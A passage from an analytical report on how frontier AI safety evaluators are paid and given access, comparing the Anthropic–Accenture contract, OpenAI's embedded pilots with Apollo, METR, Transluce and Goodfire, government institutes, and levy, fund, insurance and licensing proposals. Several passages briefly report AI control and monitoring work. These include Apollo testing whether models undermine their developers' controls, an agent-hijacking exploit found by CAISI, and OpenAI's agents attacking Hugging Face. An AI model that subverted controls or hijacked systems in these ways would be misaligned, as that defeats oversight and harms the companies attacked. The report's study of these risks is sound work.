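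Accenture is a listed company that Anthropic does not own, but it probably fails the condition on other business. The letter's word "significant" leaves some room for argument, because the 30,000 staff due for training are less than 4% of Accenture's workforce of about 799,000. However, Accenture is also Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer. Whether Accenture meets the condition on payment depends on its contract. A fixed fee would seem to satisfy it. A renewal that Anthropic granted only after a favourable report would arguably count as a reward, but outsiders could rarely prove why a company renewed.

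### METR and its donors

Anthropic is also discussing embedded evaluation with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that would use its own money for the work. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments.

AI companies therefore cannot set METR's budget or cut off its funding, although each can still decide whether to give METR access. METR's donors hold those financial powers instead. The $71 million protects METR from them only to the extent that they have already paid it or METR could enforce payment of the rest. A promise alone would leave METR exposed, as it did Meta's Oversight Board.

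Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement about its funding answers only part of this criticism, because it would still be true if METR accepted money from Anthropic investors that are not AI companies or from Anthropic staff who are not executives.

A donor with a stake in Anthropic would benefit if METR were lenient with Anthropic or harsh with its competitors, and could reward METR with another grant. Long grants would weaken METR's incentive to please the donor, but they would not affect friendships or shared beliefs. The forensic psychologists who scored offenders differently for prosecution and defence show that people can favour a side without realising it. These ties show only why METR might be biased. Outside experts could test for bias by re-examining METR's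 work on Anthropic and on other companies, and checking whether its errors tended to favour Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI models for safety risks. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

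*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a pilot by Transluce, a non-profit. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and a temporary workspace.

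OpenAI's contribution in kind still gives it some control over what Transluce can do. If Transluce wanted to run a test 10,000 times but OpenAI provided enough computing power for only 1,000, a fault that appears once in 5,000 runs would probably go unnoticed. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

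Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI will see the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, including these results, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The public would not learn about the most serious problem if it were in an internal model.

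Apollo's pilot is longer and will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them, and whether OpenAI could detect such attempts. Under the publication terms quoted in the Substack newsletter thezvi, Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

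OpenAI has more control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns from employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but might not know how serious it was.

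METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the systems that monitor models, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to debug training and improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

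That reason is ambiguous, because Goodfire's owners may have valued their independence or expected a higher price later. A future sale could bring them far more than any evaluation fee. An evaluator whose owners hoped to sell to the company it examined would have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with that company, even if a charity had guaranteed the evaluator's budget for ten years. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which may reduce such conflicts.

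None of these first engagements guarantees an evaluator continued access to OpenAI. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second assessment. METR's second assessment also needs OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI has said it plans further embedded engagements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but OpenAI can choose whom to invite.

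### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

Altman pledged in September to have evaluators with "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like".

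OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem privately would have to reveal herself to her employer. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in an outside investigation with METR, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Other employees may now be more reluctant to talk, whether or not the firings were justified.

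One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The published terms support Balesni's main complaint, though he has reason to be angry with his former employer.

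Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to exclude someone, but a company could also use the screening to keep out an investigator it expects to cause trouble.

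METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower. METR had also argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi welcomed the agreements as useful work with credible partners, but noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

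OpenAI responded that standards for embedded evaluation do not yet exist and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

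This is a reasonable defence of a first pilot. New evaluators could leak trade secrets or make a security mistake, so starting with a narrow task may be sensible. But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier. The agreements will look better if the follow-up in 2027 brings the access he described.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. This was a prediction, because OpenAI had announced the four-month pilot less than three weeks earlier.

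### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models. Taxpayers fund both, so an AI company cannot directly cut either institute's budget. The UK government usually sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, but a department can move money between its units, so AISI's funding may be less secure than its department's total. CAISI is part of a federal agency that relies on annual appropriations from Congress.

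Companies can still lobby the politicians who fund these institutes. A government may also dislike a critical finding, for example because it wants its AI industry to grow quickly. An institute inside a government department has less protection from ministers than INTOSAI recommends for a supreme audit institution.

The table applies the four powers over money to these arrangements and adds control of access.

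| Evaluator | Who supplies the money | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, for the evaluation work | Anthropic and Accenture, by bargaining | Anthropic, within the contract | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR | Donors | Donors | Donors, within the terms of their grants | Each AI company, by agreeing to work with METR | Each AI company |
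| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce for its staff; OpenAI for computing and workspace | Each for its own share | Each for its own share | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | OpenAI |
| AISI | British taxpayers | Ministers and Parliament | Ministers and Parliament | Government | Each AI company, where access is voluntary |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Congress and the administration | Congress and the administration | Government | Each AI company, where access is voluntary |

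### How a company can use access to discipline an evaluator

AI companies control access in every row of the table, including those where they supply no money. An evaluator can test a public model much as a customer can, but needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model, its training records or the raw text of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how useful this permission can be. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that could operate computers and websites for a user, and CAISI's experts used it to learn how the system worked. They later found two security faults in the released product. They first thought attackers could not exploit the faults, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI entered its agreements with both government institutes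 voluntarily.

OpenAI had good reason to welcome this discovery, because the company could fix the faults before criminals used them. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release might cost it far more. OpenAI's cooperation over security faults is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an institute that tried to stop a launch.

An evaluator can also lose funding if AI companies that don't pay it stop giving it access to their models. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $10 million a year because the evaluator can examine unreleased models at four companies. If one company withdraws access after a harsh report, the evaluator can do less of the work the foundation wanted. If the other three do the same, the foundation may give its next grant to someone else.

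The renewal model can also include access to unreleased models. Suppose an evaluator stands to lose $2 million a year, half of it surplus from its funding and half the value it places on that access. If an AI company can withdraw both after a year, the expected loss from an adverse report is $9.0 million, as before. Moving the funding to independent donors halves this to $4.5 million, assuming the donors would keep funding the evaluator even if it lost access. On the same assumption, the loss would be $4.8 million if the company could withdraw access after four months, the length of Apollo's pilot, and about $3.0 million if it had guaranteed access for another five years.

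Companies can also use access agreements to control what an evaluator publishes. METR (2026) explained in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after the company's review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

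An informal understanding is easiest to keep when an evaluator's findings are mild. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used a similar process with several companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other private information, and METR wrote each one a private report. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, so it kept some control over what the public learned.

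A company can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense if a report would show criminals how to attack a product, but a long one might let the company release the model before the public learns of the fault.

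Limited access can affect how much an evaluator discovers as well as what it reports. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. More money would have helped only if OpenAI had also allowed more people or more time.

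OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the August report, which suggests that an evaluator does not always lose access after an embarrassing investigation. But METR got a narrower assessment than it had proposed. OpenAI may have been cautious about security, reluctant to face another embarrassing report, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which from the agreement.

Apollo and Transluce have tried to make this kind of pressure more visible by securing the right to explain the limits on their work. If OpenAI refuses an important request, readers should learn of it, and the risk of bad publicity may make OpenAI less likely to refuse. But this right is less useful if a company doesn't invite the evaluator back. The evaluator can announce that it has lost access, but the company can reply that it prefers another team, and may well be able to name one.

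## Proposals for funding frontier AI auditors

No law prevented Anthropic from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Researchers, AI companies and legislators have proposed other arrangements, most of which have not yet been put into practice.

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the main options for funding auditors. Insurers could pay them, a regulator could run a pooled fund, the industry could pay a levy, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, or a scheme could combine several of these. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than an AI company to want an accurate assessment. But they ask for research rather than recommending a method, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

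They claim that even a small levy could support a much larger auditing industry. This is plausible because the industry is tiny. In January 2026, they estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including computing power, 300 would cost $150 million a year.

Business users would benefit from audits but may not fund them. A hospital that relies on an AI model, for example, wants to know about the model's faults. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and is worth $20,000 to each of 1,000 hospitals. Together they would gain $20 million, but no hospital would pay for the audit alone, and each could hope that the others would. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. That would create demand for audits, but an AI company could still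 choose and pay the auditor.

### A fund that chooses and pays the assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. AI companies would provide most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the companies and make the first contribution, but an independent non-profit would run the fund. The non-profit would decide who qualified as an assessor, choose one for each company and pay for the assessment. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period.

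Under this arrangement, a company could not replace an assessor that had angered it. The Gujarat experiment offers some support for the arrangement, though the experiment also used backchecks and the factories did not pay for the audits.

The plan's main weakness is that no law would make companies join or stop them leaving. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund has few available. It could expel a company, but a company that wanted less scrutiny might welcome that. The fund also could not force companies to give assessors adequate access, so a developer could pay its full contribution and then give the assessor only two days with an outdated model.

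Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay $9.5 million to $50 million. They compare this amount to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index. Five such companies would contribute about $48 million to $250 million a year. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

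The spending figures date from mid-2025. The charge would rise with a company's spending. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. This protects the fund if AI development becomes more expensive, but a company that doubles its data centres does not necessarily have twice as many models to assess.

### What to charge the levy on

Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, such as data centres and chips. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, because rent is a running cost. Two companies could therefore train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts.

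The owners of the rented data centres might pay instead, and would presumably pass some of the cost on in higher rents. But the charge would then fall partly on companies that train no frontier models, giving those companies a reason to oppose the scheme.

Revenue is usually easier to check and harder to disguise, and it reflects what a company can afford. However, a developer may train a dangerous model before it has any customers, and a company with other businesses would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. For example, if a search engine uses AI to answer questions and earns money from advertisements beside the answers, it is unclear how much of that money comes from AI.

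A better base for a levy is the definition of "AI-related development expenditures" in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It covers amounts that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company records them in its accounts. Rent and construction therefore count equally. In the bill, the definition determines which developers are covered rather than setting a levy, but a levy could use it too. The table applies a 0.05% charge to three invented companies.

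| Company | Charge on capital spending | Charge on revenue | Charge on development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder: spends $40 billion on its own data centres and $2 billion on other development; earns $10 billion | $20 million | $5 million | $21 million |
| Renter: spends $1 billion on equipment and $19 billion on rent and other development; earns $30 billion | $0.5 million | $15 million | $10 million |
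| Newcomer: spends $2 billion on rent and other development; earns nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

Development spending is the only base on which all three companies would pay a meaningful amount, but companies could dispute what it includes. They use the same data centres to train models and to answer customers' questions, and the bill's definition does not mention the second use. If Builder claimed that three-quarters of its data centres were for customers, its charge would fall from $21 million to $6 million, so someone would have to check the claim.

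Development spending can also jump from year to year. The bill reduces this problem for its own purposes by adding up spending over 36 months. A levy could instead use the PCAOB's method of setting the overseer's budget first and then dividing it among the payers. If the budget were $100 million and the shares followed development spending, Builder would pay about $66 million, Renter $31 million and Newcomer $3 million. The fund's income would then be known in advance, but about two-thirds of it would come from Builder.

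### How long a reserve would last

A pooled fund with a few large payers needs savings in case one of them leaves. Suppose the fund spends $100 million a year and one company supplies 40% of it. If that company leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses $40 million a year. A reserve of $100 million would cover the gap for two and a half years if the other companies kept paying. To replace the money themselves, they would each have to pay two-thirds more.

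The reserve would run out sooner if other companies also left. If companies that supplied 70% of the money left together, the reserve would last about 17 months. The fund would be most exposed in its first years, because building the reserve from an extra charge of 20% a year would take five years.

In the renewal model, a delay of two and a half years reduces the expected loss from offending the payer by 23%, or by 56% if the payer's anger fades by a fifth each year. A reserve therefore helps most when a dispute is short. A departing company might demand its share of the reserve, so the fund's rules should make all contributions irrevocable.

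A compulsory levy needs a smaller reserve because a company cannot opt out while it develops frontier AI. The reserve would mainly cover late payments, legal challenges and bankruptcies.

### Taking the choice away from the company

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June for how governments should regulate the most advanced AI. The framework would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Governments would provide public money or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depended financially on the company it examined. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, a public agency could rate evaluators by criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random.

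The framework also covers evaluators' access, which funding alone does not secure. If an evaluator lacked enough time or access for a proper evaluation, the agency could treat this as a violation. Under one enforcement option, it could then fine the developer or stop it from releasing more models until the developer corrected the problem. A developer that shut out a critical evaluator would therefore risk delaying its own releases.

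The only firm proposal in Anthropic's framework is that AI companies must engage an evaluator. Anthropic asks governments to "take steps" towards better funding and says that agencies "could" rate and assign evaluators, but it gives no budget, contribution rate or division of costs. A government could enact that requirement and leave the rest for later. AI companies would then go on choosing and paying their own evaluators, as Anthropic did with Accenture three months after it published the framework.

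Random assignment would also be difficult in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators specialise, for example Apollo Research in deception by AI models and SecureBio in biological risks. A lottery for a biological assessment might have only one or two qualified entrants. An evaluator might also try to please the agency that rated it, because its future work would depend on the rating. This is safer than trying to please the developer, unless the government wants a particular company to succeed.

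OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for explaining preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, far more fully than the institutions that would assess models. The regime's success would depend largely on those institutions, and policymakers would have to design many of them.

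### Letting insurers pay

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. An insurer that underestimated a model's dangers would have to pay the resulting claims from its own capital, so it would have reason to want an honest assessment. An auditor hired by the insurer would gain nothing by flattering the developer.

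Engineers and businesses have combined inspection with insurance before. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices. This example shows that such an arrangement can last, but not that insurance made the inspectors more honest.

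An insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the policy covers up to $1 billion, and a $20 million audit would lead to changes that halve the risk. The audit would reduce expected damage by $500 million a year, far more than it costs. But it would save the insurer only $5 million a year, so the insurer would not pay for it. The policy limit matters most for the catastrophes that concern people most about frontier AI.

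Insurers may also refuse to cover these catastrophes, because a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once, whereas a boiler explosion damages one brewery. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would work only alongside strong liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

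A developer could still look for the least demanding insurer. An insurer that was too lenient would lose out to competitors, but perhaps only after a disaster, and the managers who signed the policy might have left by then. An insurer also has no commercial reason to publish what its auditors find. The law would have to require publication for the public, and not only the insurer, to benefit from the audit.

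### Licensed verifiers and the case for direct payment

Other proposals would let AI companies keep paying their auditors but have the government license those auditors. The Institute for Law and AI traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who compares his version to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation. The government would choose a level of safety, and private verifiers would compete to check whether developers had achieved it.

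Direct payment can be arranged faster than a levy. A company and an evaluator can sign a contract as soon as they agree on terms, as Anthropic and Accenture did within a week of Amodei's pledge. A levy needs a law, an agency to write the rules and a system for collecting the money. Models could become much more dangerous in the meantime, so an imperfect audit now may prevent more harm than an independent one in three years.

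Supporters also argue that private verifiers know more than a government agency would, because they are closer to the technology and competition gives them a reason to keep their methods up to date. This is a good argument for private auditors, but not necessarily for letting developers pay them, since the same experts could do the same tests for a pooled fund.

A third argument is that verifiers need a good reputation. As DeAngelo's theory suggests, this is a weak incentive for a verifier with few clients, but a licence can strengthen it. Suppose a verifier has four equally valuable clients and would lose one by reporting honestly. If it distorts the report, it keeps all four unless someone exposes it, but if exposed it loses its licence and all its clients. Licensing could therefore make such a verifier more honest, but only if the regulator catches more than a quarter of distorted reports.

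The FRONTIER Act bill contains some of the necessary checks. A new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could order a backcheck, an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. The official's rules would also have to provide for revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be too dangerous. A verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer did not adopt. This would give verifiers a financial reason to report faults, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

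The bill greatly weakens a fourth argument for direct payment, that the threat of lawsuits keeps verifiers careful. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed, unless the injured person could prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that a verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Carelessness alone would not make them liable for such harm. The bill's sponsors may have worried that no one would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity removes a safeguard that could have offset verifiers' dependence on their clients.

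### Government evaluators

A government agency could do the auditing itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and suggests that the models could be tested either by an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's framework says that government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

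A government agency does not need AI companies as clients. The law can give it a right of access that no private evaluator can negotiate, and it can act on what it finds. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Politicians could also pressure the agency through its budget, as they can with other public auditors. Levy funding and a multi-year settlement would reduce this pressure, but neither Amodei nor Anthropic proposes them for the agency.

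A shortage of experts is a more immediate constraint. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, while its US counterpart, CAISI, has far fewer resources. An agency that had to test every frontier model from several companies would need many more people, and would have to compete with those companies to hire them.

### What laws and bills say about payment

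The laws passed so far require much less than these proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practice had become law.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored one of them, SB 813, called it the first framework of its kind in the country. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for officially recognised verifiers by the start of 2028. A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. Each year, it must also report any funding changes that affect its independence to the agency and the legislature.

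SB 813 does not require any AI company to hire a verifier. A company can therefore choose its verifier, pay it, and dismiss it without replacing it. An earlier version offered companies protection from some lawsuits if they met a verifier's standards. A version without this protection became law, although the Institute for Law and AI says the bill failed. A court may consider an audit that follows the agency's standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

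The other Californian law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, and they may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A 2025 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, expressly allowed auditors one financial interest in the client, the audit fee.

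Legislators also weakened a rule about future jobs. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. According to the summary, the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish the report and then apply. Auditors pay registration fees into a special fund, but the agency that supervises them can spend the money only if the legislature appropriates it, so the agency's funding is not secure.

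The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would go further by making audits compulsory. It has two levels:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether its safety measures were adequate.

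In both cases the developer would choose whom to hire. It could pay its yearly auditor, but the payment could not depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The parts of the bill that govern auditors and verifiers set no minimum term and do not limit a developer's right to dismiss them. A developer could therefore replace a verifier after one critical report, and the new verifier would know that the report was the reason it was hired.

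Other parts of the bill would make retaliation easier to see. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news. Verifiers would disclose their funding sources, and the US Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent they were from the AI industry. If the bill also required developers to give the government 12 months' notice and a reason before changing verifiers, retaliation would be slower and more visible.

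Illinois's SB 315, which became law in May 2026, requires annual third-party audits. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, says that Massachusetts legislators were considering evaluations every four months. Anthropic supported the proposal, and Google and OpenAI opposed it. In early September, a legislative committee had not yet decided whether to keep the proposal in a larger economic bill.

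More frequent evaluations would catch new dangers sooner, but they could give a company more opportunities to change evaluators. In the renewal model, the expected loss from an adverse report rises from $9.0 million to $9.7 million if the client can withdraw after four months instead of a year. A law could avoid this by requiring several evaluations under one multi-year contract.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to undergo independent external evaluation. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the requirements of the AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Signatories must undergo evaluation only to the extent that they can find a qualified assessor. If assessors lack funding, companies could therefore be excused from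 evaluation, which makes a fund to train and support new assessors more valuable.

### The proposals compared

Nobody has tested how any of these funding arrangements affects the honesty of AI evaluators, so the evidence in the table comes from other fields.

| Proposal | Who supplies the money | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Who chooses the evaluator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
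| Voluntary pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | AI companies, perhaps with donors | A formula: 0.05% of AI capital spending | Each company, for its own share | The fund | Gujarat, for a central pool with backchecks; none that companies would keep paying |
| Compulsory levy | AI companies | A public authority, under a rule | The legislature or supervising authority | A public authority or the levy body | The PCAOB, for secure collection; none on the accuracy of reports |
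| Public or pooled money with random assignment (Anthropic) | Taxpayers or AI companies | Not specified | The government or the contributors | A public agency, by lottery | Gujarat, for a lottery with backchecks; none on rating evaluators |
| Insurer-paid assessment (Institute for Law and AI) | Insurers, out of developers' premiums | Insurer | Insurer, or the developer by changing insurer | Insurer | None |
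| Licensed private verifiers (Hadfield; Fathom) | AI company | AI company and verifier, by bargaining | AI company, at renewal or by dismissal | AI company, from a licensed list | Bond ratings and factory audits suggest leniency towards payers; none on licensing |
| Payment by business users | Businesses that use AI | Users | Users | Users | Factory auditors reported slightly more violations when brands paid; none on sharing the cost |
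| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | Legislature and government | Legislature and government | Government | Surveys of public auditors show frequent budget interference; none on the accuracy of reports |
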